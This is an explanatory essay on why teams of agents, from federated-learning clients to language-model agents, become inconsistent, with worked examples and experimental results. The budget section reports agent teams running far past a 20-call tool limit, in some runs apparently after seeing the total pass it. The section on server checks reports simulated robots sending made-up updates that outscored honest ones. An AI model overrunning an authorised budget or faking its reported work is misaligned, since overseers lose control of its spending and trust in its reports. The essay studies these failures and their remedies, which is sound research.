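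Unequal dataset sizes can cause the same problem as unequal processors. In the original version of FedAvg, each client makes a fixed number of passes over its data, so a client with ten times as much data takes ten times as many steps. The server also gives it ten times the weight, so with a small learning rate it has 100 times the influence. Its data are counted twice, just as a robot's estimate was counted twice during map merging when its teammate sent it back.

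Wang and colleagues prove that more training rounds cannot remove the error. The squared gradient of the intended objective should fall to zero, but it has a floor proportional to χ²κ². χ² is the sum of (pᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ over all clients and measures how far the actual weights are from the intended ones, while κ² measures how much the clients' gradients differ. The floor disappears if the actual weights match the intended ones or if all clients have the same loss function.

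### Dividing by the number of steps

The simplest remedy is to limit every client to the number of steps the slowest one can finish, but fast clients would then be idle for much of the round. FedProx, an earlier method, adds a penalty that keeps each client's model closer to the shared one. According to Wang and colleagues, a stronger penalty reduces the inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it, and slows training.

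FedNova divides each client's change to the model by the number of training steps the client took, then averages the results. The server multiplies this average by a typical number of steps to keep training fast. The multiplier affects training speed but not the point where the model settles.

In the example, the first client's change is −0.1x. The second client's is 0.651(10 − x), which FedNova divides by ten. The two cancel when

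0.1x = 0.0651(10 − x)

so x = 3.94. This is much closer to 5 than 8.67 is, but now the first client has too much influence. The second client's later steps are shorter than its first, so the average of its ten steps understates how strongly its data pull on the shared model.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the second client moves only a little in ten steps, so the steps are nearly equal in length and the model settles at 4.89. FedNova therefore removes the weighting error completely only as the steps become small, and the convergence proof uses a smaller learning rate the more rounds there are. Smaller steps also slow training. With the server's multiplier set to 5.5, the average number of steps, the model covers 99% of the distance to its final value in eight rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 and in 84 rounds at 0.01.

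### Drift with equal step counts

The model can also converge to the wrong point when all clients do the same amount of work. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call the cause *client drift* in *SCAFFOLD*. During local training, each client moves towards its own optimum, and the average of these optima may not be the optimum of the average loss.

With equal step counts, the two clients in the first example would settle at exactly 5, the right answer, because their losses are equally curved. Suppose instead that the second client's loss is 3(x − 10)²/2. The same error now adds three times as much to its loss, and the right answer is 7.5. Both clients take ten steps per round at a learning rate of 0.1. The first gets 65% of the way to 0 and the second gets 97% of the way to 10, so the model settles where 0.651x = 0.972(10 − x), at 5.99. With even more local steps, both would reach their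 own optima and the average would be 5, as if both clients' errors counted equally. FedNova makes no difference because the step counts are already equal.

| | Settles at, learning rate 0.1 | Settles at, learning rate 0.01 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step and ten steps, FedAvg | 8.67 | 9.05 | 5 |
| One step and ten steps, FedNova | 3.94 | 4.89 | 5 |
| Ten steps each, unequal curvature, FedAvg or FedNova | 5.99 | 7.33 | 7.5 |

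Smaller steps reduce drift but not the weighting error, which they make slightly worse in this case. The error that FedNova leaves in the first example is also a form of drift.

Molly Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculates how much accuracy clients give up for faster training. Her formula covers quadratic losses like these, with curvatures between μ and L, and clients that all follow the same local procedure. The largest possible error is

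ζ(L − μχ)/(2μL√χ)

ζ is the typical size (root mean square) of the clients' gradients at the right answer. χ compares how quickly a round corrects errors in the directions of highest and lowest curvature, and lower values allow faster convergence. In the second example, μ = 1, L = 3, ζ = 7.5 and χ = 1.49, so the error is at most 1.54, and the actual error is 1.51. With one local step, χ is 3 and the error is zero. If the clients train until they reach their own optima, χ is 1 and the bound is 2.5, exactly the gap between 7.5 and 5. An AI system contributed substantially to the proofs and no independent expert has certified them, but the formula holds in this example.

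### SCAFFOLD's correction

SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Client i keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient at the shared model, and the server keeps the average c of these estimates. In each step, the client uses

its current gradient − cᵢ + c

This correction replaces the client's gradient at the shared model with the average gradient. In the first example, the clients' gradients at the shared model are x and x − 10, and their average is x − 5. After the first round, when both clients have estimates, the correction changes the first client's gradient at any point y from y to y − 5, and the second's from y − 10 to y − 5. Both clients therefore move toward 5, however many steps they take.

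If the curvatures differ, the correction is exact only at the shared model and becomes less accurate as the client moves away. Repeated rounds still converge to 7.5 in the second example. The gradients there are 7.5 and −7.5, which average to zero, so the corrected gradient is zero for both clients and neither moves.

SCAFFOLD doubles the data that clients send, and each client has to store its estimate between rounds. Unequal step counts can also make training diverge, as happened with VRLSGD, a correction method similar to SCAFFOLD, when Wang and colleagues simulated 30 clients with randomly varying step counts.

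### The original experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues divided a set of handwritten characters among 100 clients. They sorted the data in one version, so that clients held different characters, and shuffled it in the other. The table shows how many rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy.

| Passes over local data per round | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, shuffled | SCAFFOLD, shuffled |
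|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 83 | 60 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 4 | 4 |

On the sorted data, a method in which each client took only one step per round needed 317 rounds. With clients this different, FedAvg needed more rounds than that once clients made five passes over their data per round. With shuffled data, more local work helped FedAvg and SCAFFOLD about equally. The difference in final accuracy was small, with a neural network trained on the sorted data reaching 80.1% with SCAFFOLD and 78.7% with FedAvg.

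Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 16 clients that took between 16 and 408 steps per round. FedNova raised accuracy after 100 rounds from 60.7% to 66.3%, or from 65.3% to 73.3% when the clients used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. When the number of passes over the data varied from round to round, SCAFFOLD reached 74.7% with or without FedNova's normalization. SCAFFOLD with normalization and momentum reached 79.2%.

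These experiments show that the remedies help, but not how much of the improvement comes from optimizing the right objective. After a fixed number of rounds, a model may score badly because it is converging to a solution of the wrong objective or because it has not yet converged.

### Work from 2025 and 2026, and robot teams

Researchers still build on both remedies. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) uses the same division by step count to correct for clients that train longer. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction as one that exactly cancels a client's gradient at the shared optimum. *Federated learning for remote IoT over LPWAN* (2026) applies SCAFFOLD to sensors that monitor structures. Each client has data from only one class, and the paper reports steadier and faster training than with FedAvg.

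Robots are a difficult case. Their tasks, bodies and surroundings vary widely, which makes their updates drift apart (*ForgeVLA*, 2026). They also routinely lose contact with servers and one another, according to *SwiftBot* (2026), so some are likely to contribute less often than others. For robots that learn to navigate by trial and error, *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) cites a proof that the more their environments differ, the further the average of their policies is from the best policy.

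Several recent systems group similar robots and average only within each group. *FeDepth* (2026) does this for robots that learn to judge distance from a single camera image, because wheeled, flying and legged robots collect such different data. *FedDRMan* (Pal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) groups object-handling robots by whether their updates are compatible. Its best average success rate on the LIBERO benchmark was 80.7%, 11.6 percentage points above the strongest federated method in the comparison.

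Grouping changes the goal from training one shared model to training one for each group. If the two clients in the first example formed separate groups, they would settle at 0 and 10 with no error, but they would no longer learn from each other. Separate models may be sensible for a drone and a legged robot, but they don't help a federation that needs one model for everybody. Each group also has less data to learn from.

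### What the server can check

Comparing the sizes of the updates would mislead the server in the first example. At 8.67, the first client moves the model by −0.87 and the second by +0.87, so the updates look balanced. At 5, the correct answer, they are −0.5 and +3.26. The server can detect the problem from the step counts, because at 8.67 the first client moves the model as far in one step as the second does in ten.

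However, a client may misreport its step count. If the second client took ten steps but reported one, FedNova would settle at 8.67, just as FedAvg does. The server could not detect the error from the update alone, since a single step on a steeper loss could produce the same change.

Checks on update size work better against broken robots than against dishonest ones. *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco's doctoral thesis, simulated 15 robots that trained a shared model on one another's movements, with a program on a blockchain in place of the server. Without checks, a single robot sending random numbers stopped the model from converging. With checks, the program rejected any update more than about five times the normal size, which excluded most of the faulty ones. It ranked the rest by how close their size was to the median and rewarded the robots near the top with tokens they needed to keep participating.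 But robots that did no training and made up updates of a plausible size consistently earned more tokens than honest ones. Such a ranking could also penalize an honest robot that had seen something unusual, which would shift the objective further from that robot's data.

A more direct check is to stop the long local runs and ask every client for its gradient at the final model. The average of these gradients, using the intended weights, should be zero. At 8.67, the gradients are 8.67 and −1.33, which average 3.67, so the model has settled at the wrong point. At 5, they are 5 and −5, which average zero. The check takes one extra round, but all the clients, or a representative sample, must take part. For a neural network, a zero average shows only that the model has reached a flat point, which may not be the best one. Gradients can also reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues note that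 the gradients of some simple text models show exactly which words a user has typed.

Clients can instead test the model on data held back from training and report only the loss. A large gap between their losses is a reason to suspect the model, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. FedAvg's model in the first example, 8.67, gives losses of 37.6 and 0.9, but the correct answer in the second example also gives unequal losses, 28.1 and 9.4. The weighted average of the losses is more informative when the server has several models to compare. In the first example, it is 19.2 for FedAvg's model, 13.1 for FedNova's and 12.5 for the best possible one.

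A falling loss is much weaker evidence. If FedAvg starts at 20 in the first example, the average loss falls in every round, from 125 to 19.2, and then levels off well above 12.5. The average may also leave out some clients. Pacheco averages the loss only over the robots that contribute to each round, so this average could fall while the model gets worse for robots that are out of contact.

The clients' agreement is also weak evidence that the shared model is right, since the server sends them all the same model at the start of each round. Their updates cancel when training converges, but Molly Wang shows that the shared model can still be wrong at that point, even if every client has solved its local problem exactly.

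These checks all require the federation to have chosen an objective. Two hospitals might weight their losses equally or by number of patients, and *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for serving some clients much worse than others. Each choice can lead to a different model, and the server cannot infer from the updates which one the members would prefer.

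## Language-model agents that combine claims and share a budget

Federated learning clients exchange numbers under a fixed procedure. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools to carry them out, has far more freedom. It can make a claim that another agent relies on, change a shared file or spend money. A team of these agents can reach a contradiction by combining claims that are each reasonable, or exceed a shared limit through actions that are each permitted.

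### Two forecasts that do not add up

Suppose a planning agent wants to know whether a bill will pass. One agent puts the probability that it passes at 0.7, and another puts the probability that it fails at 0.5. The bill will either pass or fail, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

If the planner used these numbers as prices, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it fails. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not the bill passed. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

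*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measures the problem by the distance from the combined forecast to the nearest coherent one, and calls this distance the *compositional residual*. For an event and its complement, finding the nearest coherent pair subtracts half of the excess over 1 from each number. Here that gives 0.6 and 0.4, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14.

The same repair, called projection, works for any number of outcomes when exactly one of them will occur. With m outcomes, it subtracts (sum − 1)/m from each probability, as long as none becomes negative, and the residual is |sum − 1|/√m. In one of Kotawala's examples, four agents each estimated the chance that the largest US AI start-up to go public in 2026 would come from a different sector. No agent knew that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their estimates added up to 2.5, which gives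 a residual of 0.75.

Under the replacement test, neither of the bill's forecasters is at fault if they read different evidence, because a perfect reasoner could arrive at either number depending on which evidence it read. If they read the same evidence, at least one of them probably misjudged it.

### When separate checks are enough

Kotawala considers teams in which each question belongs to one agent and the planner simply collects the answers. If each agent's own answers are coherent, the combined answers are certain to be coherent only when no constraint links questions that belong to different agents.

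The proof considers two cases. Without such a link, any combination of coherent parts is allowed, so the residual is always zero. With a link, some combination satisfies every agent's own constraints but violates the shared one. If each agent gives its part of that combination, the collection is incoherent even though every agent is coherent.

Only logical links between claims restrict which probabilities are coherent. Rain in Paris and rain in Lyon are correlated, but two agents can assign them any probabilities and remain coherent, because it can rain in either city without raining in the other. If a third agent estimates the probability that it rains in both cities, its estimate must not exceed either of the other two.

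The team could avoid the problem by asking every agent every question and averaging the answers. If each agent's probabilities for passing and failing add up to 1, the averages do too, whereas the averages in the GDP example contradicted one another because GDP is a product. But a team of four agents would need four times as many answers, so planners usually divide up the questions instead.

Projection also improves accuracy if the true probabilities satisfy the constraint, reducing the squared error by at least the square of the residual. If the bill's true chance of passing is 90%, the total squared error falls from 0.20 for the original pair to 0.18 for the repaired one, so the repaired forecast is coherent but still badly wrong. If the constraint is wrong, for example because it omits a fifth sector, the repair can increase the error.

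### Testing 1,876 combinations of answers

Kotawala had four models answer 469 groups of related questions and made each model's own answers coherent. Four times per group, a program randomly assigned each question to one of the models and combined their answers, giving 1,876 combinations. Any inconsistency in these combinations came from mixing answers from different models.

| Relation between the questions | Combinations | Residual above zero |
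|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes occurs | 268 | 94% |
| An event and its complement | 536 | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | 536 | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 536 | 33% |

The 66% is close to the most one could expect, because about a quarter of the random assignments give both questions to the same model, whose answers already agree.

Differences between models explain only part of the residual. When Kotawala used four separate runs of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the average residual remained. Random assignment also explains only part of it. A planning model that chose the specialists and wrote their instructions roughly halved the residual on 20 groups, from 0.231 to 0.113, but the residual did not reach zero in any group.

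### What the inconsistency costs a bettor

Kotawala estimated the practical cost by simulating 1,770 bets on questions whose answers had become known. The bettor divided a stake among the outcomes in proportion to the agents' probabilities. Correcting the probabilities for coherence before betting raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, or about 12% more money per bet if the bettor keeps reinvesting. With two other betting rules that already include such a correction, the gain was 0.006 and could have been due to chance.

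Even the larger gain shows only that projection worked better than simple rescaling on these questions. It does not measure losses to a Dutch book, because dividing a stake in proportion to the probabilities already makes the shares add up to one. For the bill, the bettor would put 58% on passing and 42% on failing, compared with 60% and 40% after the repair. The repaired bet pays 3% more if the bill passes and 4% less if it fails. An agent that acts on each probability separately is in more danger, because it might prepare both for the bill to pass and for it to fail.

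The size of the residual was a useful sign of how much a bet would gain from the repair. The half of the bets with the smallest residuals gained nothing, while the quarter with the largest gained 0.221 on average.

### Three remedies that fell short

Kotawala also tried three remedies that rely on language models instead of geometry, all on questions where exactly one of several outcomes occurs.

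| | Average residual | Groups with a residual above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.214 | 86% |
| Agents search the web | 0.283 | 87% |
| Prompts mention the other outcomes | 0.066 | 53% |
| Another model combines the answers | 0.028 | 15% |
| Projection | 0 | 0% |

Searching the web left 20 of 30 groups no better or worse off. Those 30 groups started from an average of 0.260, so the increase was smaller than it appears in the table. The other two remedies reduced the residual a lot on average but made some groups worse. Kotawala counts all three as failures because none reliably removes the residual.

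The comparison favours projection, as Kotawala acknowledges, because the program received the constraint in mathematical form and the models had to work it out from text. A strong reasoning model left no residual in 200 trials when it could question the specialists repeatedly before answering. It needed about 6.7 calls per question, whereas projection needs one call and a millisecond of computing.

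Projection works only if someone declares the constraint in advance, which is easy for a form with fixed fields but hard for a long conversation between agents. Most of the experiments simulated how questions reach the agents, so the results do not show how often real teams are incoherent. Three workshops at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, accepted preliminary versions of the work in 2026.

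### Situations that look alike

Adjusting the agents' answers cannot supply a fact that none of them has. Heng proves exactly when a missing fact prevents a team from guaranteeing a valid action.

Let x be a possible situation, Ω(x) what the agent observes in it, and C(x) the set of valid actions in it. By the theorem, an agent can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every observation, all the situations that could produce it share at least one valid action.

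The proof has two directions:

- Suppose the agent always acts validly. For a given observation, it takes the same action in every situation that could lie behind it. That action must be valid in all of them, so they share it.
- Suppose the situations behind each observation share a valid action. The agent can pick that action whenever it makes the observation, and it will be valid in whichever situation is real.

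For example, an agent must report the current value of a shared setting. The log shows a change from 10 to 20, but the last entry, which either raised the value to 30 or restored it to 10, is missing. The agent can't tell which happened, so it can't guarantee a correct report. If it may also reply that it needs to see the last entry, it can guarantee a valid reply, because that reply is valid in both cases. Waymo's cars did something similar when they asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals, but this delayed them.

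Adding agents doesn't help if they only talk to one another. No agent in this example has seen the missing entry, and each message depends only on what the agents have observed and on earlier messages, so the conversation would be the same in both cases. The team would fail even if every member were a perfect reasoner. The two robots in front of the passages, by contrast, could solve their problem by talking because one had seen the rubble and the other had seen the beam.

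### The best possible guess

An agent that cannot be certain can still guess. Suppose k situations look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent may choose at random, but it must use the same probabilities in every situation. If pᵢ is its chance of acting validly in situation i, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ 1

because the valid actions never overlap. At least one of these chances is therefore no higher than 1/k. If ten different faults trigger the same alarm and each needs a different repair, no agent can promise better than a 10% chance of success in every case.

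Choosing at random succeeds more often when the sets of valid actions overlap. For example, if the valid actions in three situations are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, choosing among a, b and c at random succeeds two times in three.

The 1/k limit applies to the worst case. If one of the ten faults causes 90% of the alarms, an agent that always assumes this fault will be right 90% of the time but wrong whenever another fault occurs. Experience can thus raise an agent's average success without guaranteeing success on every fault.

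The remedy is to show the agent the facts that distinguish the situations. Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard, but Heng describes a practical way to find an adequate one. A program looks for two situations that appear identical but need different actions, adds a fact that distinguishes them, and repeats until no such pair remains. In 200 simulated purchasing projects with changing approval rules, this method made no avoidable errors at 28% of the cost of showing every fact. The lack of avoidable errors was guaranteed in advance because the simulations were small enough for the program to check every situation.

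### Hiding the last event

Heng tested the theorem on a single model, gpt-6-sol, with 40 tasks. Each task contained a log of 60 events in which three teams changed, reverted or reapplied versions of a shared setting, and the model had to name the current version. Each task had one form that showed the last event and another that hid it, which left three answers equally possible. Guessing would get about 13 of the 40 right.

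| | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 40, 40 and 40 | 12, 17 and 14 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 | 13 |
| Majority of five answers | 40 | 13 (of 39) |
| Search tool that cannot show the event | 40 | 13 |
| Search tool that can show the event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 | 40 |

No method was significantly better than guessing while the event stayed hidden. The theorem guarantees this if the log contains no clue, so the result mainly confirms that Heng hid the event properly. The sentence that restored a perfect score also revealed the answer. The model's stated confidence is more informative, since it fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, close to its actual success rate.

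A companion study by Heng tested two Claude models on 80 new tasks. Both answered all 80 correctly when told the current version. Without that information, guessing would get about 27 right, but Claude Opus 5.5 got between 13 and 21, depending on the method, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most six. The hidden event changed the version in every task, but Haiku named the version from just before the event in 76 of the 80.

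### A budget that belongs to the whole team

A team can also fail when its members have plenty of information. Suppose a team is allowed to run 20 commands and has already run 16. Two agents check the total at the same moment, see that four remain, and each start three. Each request fits the limit on its own, but together they bring the total to 22.

More careful checking by each agent would not solve this, because the limit applies to total spending and each agent controls only its own part. For any shared budget, two agents that start from the same balance can each make a purchase that fits the budget on its own, but the two purchases together can exceed it. This happens, for example, if each agent spends the whole amount.

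Heng tested such a limit on TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier. In one task, the team could make at most 20 calls to a tool that runs commands. Each version of the team attempted the task five times.

| | Runs over the limit | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that sees the running total | 4 of 5 | 29 (median) |
| Tool refuses the 21st call | 0 of 5 | 20 |

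The result in the last row was guaranteed, because the tool refuses the 21st call. Refusing calls did not reduce the teams' average progress on the task. That finding is more useful, but the evidence for it is weak because each row has only five runs.

Simultaneous spending probably doesn't explain the middle row, which is the most surprising result. Two agents acting at the same moment might overshoot the limit by a few calls, but a median of 29 suggests that agents kept going after the total had passed 20. An agent that knows the limit, sees that the team has reached it and still runs another command is no longer acting sensibly on its local view. So displaying the total may have changed the problem from a failure of the team to a failure of individual agents.

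An earlier guard meant to enforce the limit made no difference in 27 runs. It counted entries in the task's internal ledger, while the teams were overspending on shell commands.

Budget failures also occur outside benchmarks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with deployed agents, including exhausted budgets and runaway loops. The count does not show how common such incidents are, and a single agent can also get stuck in a loop.

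### A ledger or fixed quotas

A team can protect a shared budget with a *ledger*, a single record of everything its members have spent. The program that keeps the ledger must check each request against the remaining budget and record the expense in one step. If it approved a request and recorded it later, two agents could both get approval for the last call the budget allows.

Fixed quotas, which database engineers call escrow, divide the budget in advance. If the quotas add up to 20 and every agent stays within its quota, the team can't exceed 20, and the agents don't need to contact one another or check a central record.

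Quotas are less flexible than a ledger. In one of Heng's tests, the executor had 14 calls and the verifier had six. If the executor needed 16 calls and the verifier needed two, the total of 18 would fit the budget, but the executor would still have to stop at 14. A ledger would allow all 18. But with a ledger, a busy executor could use up the whole budget before the verifier had a turn, while a quota reserves the verifier's share. In a federation, members must also agree on who keeps the ledger or how to divide the quotas.

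Both methods prevented overspending in all five runs. Teams with quotas completed the task in four runs and teams with the ledger in two, but the ledger teams also had to pass a sign-off check, so the two counts are not a fair comparison. A cruder rule, which refused any call that would leave fewer than five, also kept teams within the budget but left part of it unused.

### Changes that somebody undoes

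Checking an action when it takes effect does not ensure that its result lasts. Heng studied this with a simulated telephone company from the τ²-bench benchmark, where a customer controls a phone and an assistant controls the customer's account.

In 15 runs, the simulation undid a change to the account after the assistant made it. Without a guard, the assistant scored zero in every run. An ordinary guard that checked company policy before each change raised the average score only to 0.07, because the original changes had all been valid. Heng's software kept checking that each change was still in place and notified the assistant if it wasn't. The assistant then redid the change in all 15 runs.

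The simulation could also alter a fact after the assistant had read it. The ordinary guard let the assistant act on outdated information in all ten runs of this kind. Heng's software prevented this in all ten by checking version numbers, much as the discovery service for drone flights does. Both guards got full marks on the benchmark, so the score did not reveal the outdated decisions. When a change broke a rule that the ordinary guard already checked, the two guards did equally well.

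Heng deliberately put these faults into the simulation, so the results show that the software can handle them but not how often they arise in practice.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

Heng, the sole author of "Global Coherence", works for a company, Tote AI. The preprint first appeared in October 2026, and the November revision names no journal or conference. Heng promises to release the code and records later, and the only replication the preprint cites is Heng's own. The budget study used one model and five runs per version of the team. But Heng fixed the design of the agent experiments before scoring them and reported the guard that failed. The look-alike theorem does not depend on the experiments, and a reader can check its proof in a few minutes.

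Independent researchers have collected and classified failures. In the best-known scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), Cemri and colleagues (2025) sort 14 types of failure into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives the original shares of failures, based on more than 200 records of teams at work, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the scheme to another system.

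| | Original study | Another system |
|---|---|---|
| System design and task specification | 42% | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | 32% |
| Checking of results | 21% | 24% |

The similar shares suggest that the groups are useful beyond the original data. Those data now cover 1,642 records from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The middle row includes agents that ignore another agent's message or stray from the task, which are often individual mistakes, so it does not measure how often agents that each act sensibly become inconsistent as a group. A shared budget with nobody in charge of it could also be counted in the top row, as a design failure.

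Some cases fit MAST poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines teams that forecast prediction markets. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, which MAST would count as a communication failure. In another, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates, which matches no single MAST type. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private and act for different people. It lists failures with no equivalent in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed skill. Some MAST types, such as losing the shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own history.

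### Would stronger models help?

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes MAST's conclusion that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" and proposes redundancy and consensus among agents instead. Consensus can correct independent mistakes, but Heng's majority vote was no better than guessing when every voter lacked the same fact.

Better models remove some failures. In *MASLab* (2025), when a fairly small model ran one popular framework, answers in the wrong format made up between about a fifth and 57% of the failures, depending on the test. A stronger model would probably make far fewer of these errors.

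In Kotawala's comparison, a panel of stronger models from spring 2026 reduced the average residual on questions with several possible outcomes by 39%, from 0.118 to 0.072. However, the share of combinations with some inconsistency was slightly higher, at 98% compared with 94%. The strong panel included GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, so the results probably understate what such models can do, especially since a reasoning planner removed the residual completely in the other test.

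These results cover particular failures and models, so they do not show what share of all team failures a stronger model would prevent. The look-alike theorem rules out improvement only where the necessary fact is missing, so it does not apply to the teams that could see their running total. In those teams, a more reliable model might stop at 20.

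## What the cases share and which checks catch each failure

The right check depends on the cause of the failure. The two robots at the passages collided because neither knew what the other had seen. More information would have prevented that collision, but two agents that spend at the same moment can exceed a shared budget even if both can see the balance.

### Four causes

| Cause | Case | What was inconsistent | Who could have seen it | Check or rule |
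|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Two robots at the passages | Actions | Neither robot, unless they shared observations | Action-consistency check |
| Missing information | Two drone operators filing at once | Planned actions | The discovery service | Version check before registration |
| Missing information | Agents with a hidden log entry | Claims | Nobody on the team | Supply the missing entry |
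| Pieces that do not fit | Three robots voting at a door | Beliefs | Whoever counts the votes | Compare the verdicts with the rule before moving |
| Pieces that do not fit | Merged maps | Measurements | Whoever collects a full loop of them | Loop test |
| Pieces that do not fit | Überlingen | Actions | The Tupolev crew, who heard both commands | Fixed priority for the advisory |
| Pieces that do not fit | Federated learning | Objectives | The server, if it asks for step counts or gradients | Corrected updates and a final gradient check |
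| Pieces that do not fit | Two forecasts for one bill | Claims | The planner | Projection |
| Limit without an owner | Waymo's remote assistants | Actions (requests for help) | Waymo, which received every request | Surge alert and blackout marker |
| Limit without an owner | A team's tool budget | Actions | The program that runs the tool | Ledger or quotas |
| No stable outcome, or a bad one | Internet routing | Preferences | Nobody, while policies stay private | Gao–Rexford conditions |
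| No stable outcome, or a bad one | Robots face to face in a corridor | Actions | Both robots | A rule that breaks the tie |

The cases fit these groups only roughly. Waymo was responsible for the limit on its assistants' time, but nothing protected that limit against a surge. Federated learning is a loose fit because the clients' results combine into one model, though not the intended one. Überlingen also involved missing information, because the controller never heard about the advisory.

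Seeing a conflict is not always enough to resolve it. The Tupolev crew and the robots in the corridor could see the conflicts they faced, but they had no clear rule for what to do next. In most of the other cases, only someone who could compare several components could see the conflict.

### When every pair of constraints fits

Suppose robots A, B and C can each use radio channel 1 or 2. A and B must use the same channel, and so must B and C, but A and C must use different ones to avoid interference. Any two of these constraints can be satisfied together, but not all three, because the first two force A and C onto the same channel.

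Heng explains how a pairwise check can miss this contradiction. Suppose the robots compare the options that each constraint leaves open. The A–B and A–C constraints both allow A to use either channel, so the robots find no conflict over A. The same is true of B and C, and the check passes. If the robots compared the channels they had chosen, they would see at least one constraint fail. But agents usually exchange plans and ranges of options before they commit to anything, so they may discover the contradiction late. The loop test would find it immediately, because the loop adds up to 1 instead of 0 when "same" counts as 0 and "different" as 1.

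Database researchers established in the early 1980s when pairwise checks are enough. Two constraints agree if they leave open the same options for whatever they share. In Heng's restatement, Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved that constraints that agree in pairs are always consistent as a whole if their overlaps form a tree. The tree must link the constraints so that any variable two of them share also appears in every constraint on the path between them. If the overlaps contain a cycle, some sets of constraints agree in pairs but are inconsistent as a whole.

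A tree works because one can build a solution outwards from any starting point. Without the A–C constraint, the A–B and B–C constraints share only B. If A and B both use channel 1, some choice for C must fit, because the B–C constraint also allows B to use channel 1. Each further constraint shares settled variables only with its neighbour in the tree, so it cannot clash with a choice made elsewhere. In a cycle, the last constraint must fit earlier choices on both sides, and it may not allow that combination.

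If a planner hands work to a programmer, who hands it to a tester, the three form a tree. A team also forms a tree if its members each reconcile only with a coordinator that holds all the shared data. Three teams that each share an interface with the other two form a cycle.

When there is a cycle, pairwise checks are no longer guaranteed to work in general, but they may still work for a particular kind of constraint. For example, comparing drone flight plans in pairs is enough even when the plans overlap in cycles.

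### Why larger groups are not a general answer

Checking three constraints at a time would catch the radio contradiction, but no fixed number is enough for every problem. In a ring of five robots, suppose four neighbouring pairs must use the same channel and the fifth pair must use different ones. Any four of these constraints can hold together, so only a check of all five finds the contradiction. Checking five at a time would miss the same kind of contradiction in a ring of six, and larger rings would need still larger checks.

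For some constraints, checking every group of a fixed size is enough. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite collection of convex areas on a plane share a point, then all of them share a point. An area is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If each robot can reach a convex area of an open floor, the robots can therefore check whether they have a possible meeting point by comparing every group of three areas. The theorem does not cover exact distance readings, because each reading places a beacon on the rim of a circle, and a rim is not convex.

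To measure how many errors short loops miss, Heng planted 600 in networks of "same" and "different" labels. Testing every loop of up to three links caught 18% of the errors, and extending the limit to six links caught 66%. Randomly chosen loops caught 95% overall but only 77% on the hardest network. A network can therefore pass any of these partial checks and still contain errors. The spanning-tree method that also works for maps caught all 600, as a theorem guarantees, and needed about four comparisons per network, compared with nearly 15 for the loops of up to six links.

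### Hidden conflicts in matched vocabularies

Heng also looked for such conflicts in public data from an annual evaluation in which programs match terms among seven vocabularies about academic conferences. Each program compares two vocabularies at a time and links terms that seem to mean the same thing. A chain of links through several vocabularies can end at a different term in the vocabulary where it started. In 2025, for example, five programs produced chains that equated "Author" with "Author of paper" within a single vocabulary.

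Of the 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained a conflict that no pairwise comparison could reveal. So did five of the seven from 2025, and checking triangles would have found 78% of that year's conflicts. These conflicts are warnings rather than proven errors, because the test assumes that two terms in one vocabulary never mean the same thing. Still, the conflicting chains do seem to contain more wrong links. In 2025, 42% of their links were missing from a hand-checked reference list, compared with 27% of other links, though the list is incomplete and a missing link may still be correct.

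Heng then gave a language model 40 tasks built from this material, each with a hidden conflict. An agent that saw all the links resolved every conflict. When separate agents running the same model each handled one pair of vocabularies, the merged result still contained a hidden conflict in nine tasks. A pairwise check found none of the nine, and a check of the whole network found all of them. The model could evidently resolve the conflicts, but no agent saw the whole chain after the split. The network check also raised no false alarms in 20 tasks without a conflict, though 20 tasks are too few to rule out occasional false alarms.

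### Why repair is harder than detection

Repairing the nine conflicts went less well. The software reported each conflict to every agent on the chain, and each agent deleted its own link, although one deletion per conflict would have been enough. Each agent responded sensibly to the warning, but together they overcorrected, like two robots that both swerve by the full distance. The agents removed 47 links in total, and their average F1 score, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of right links they found, fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

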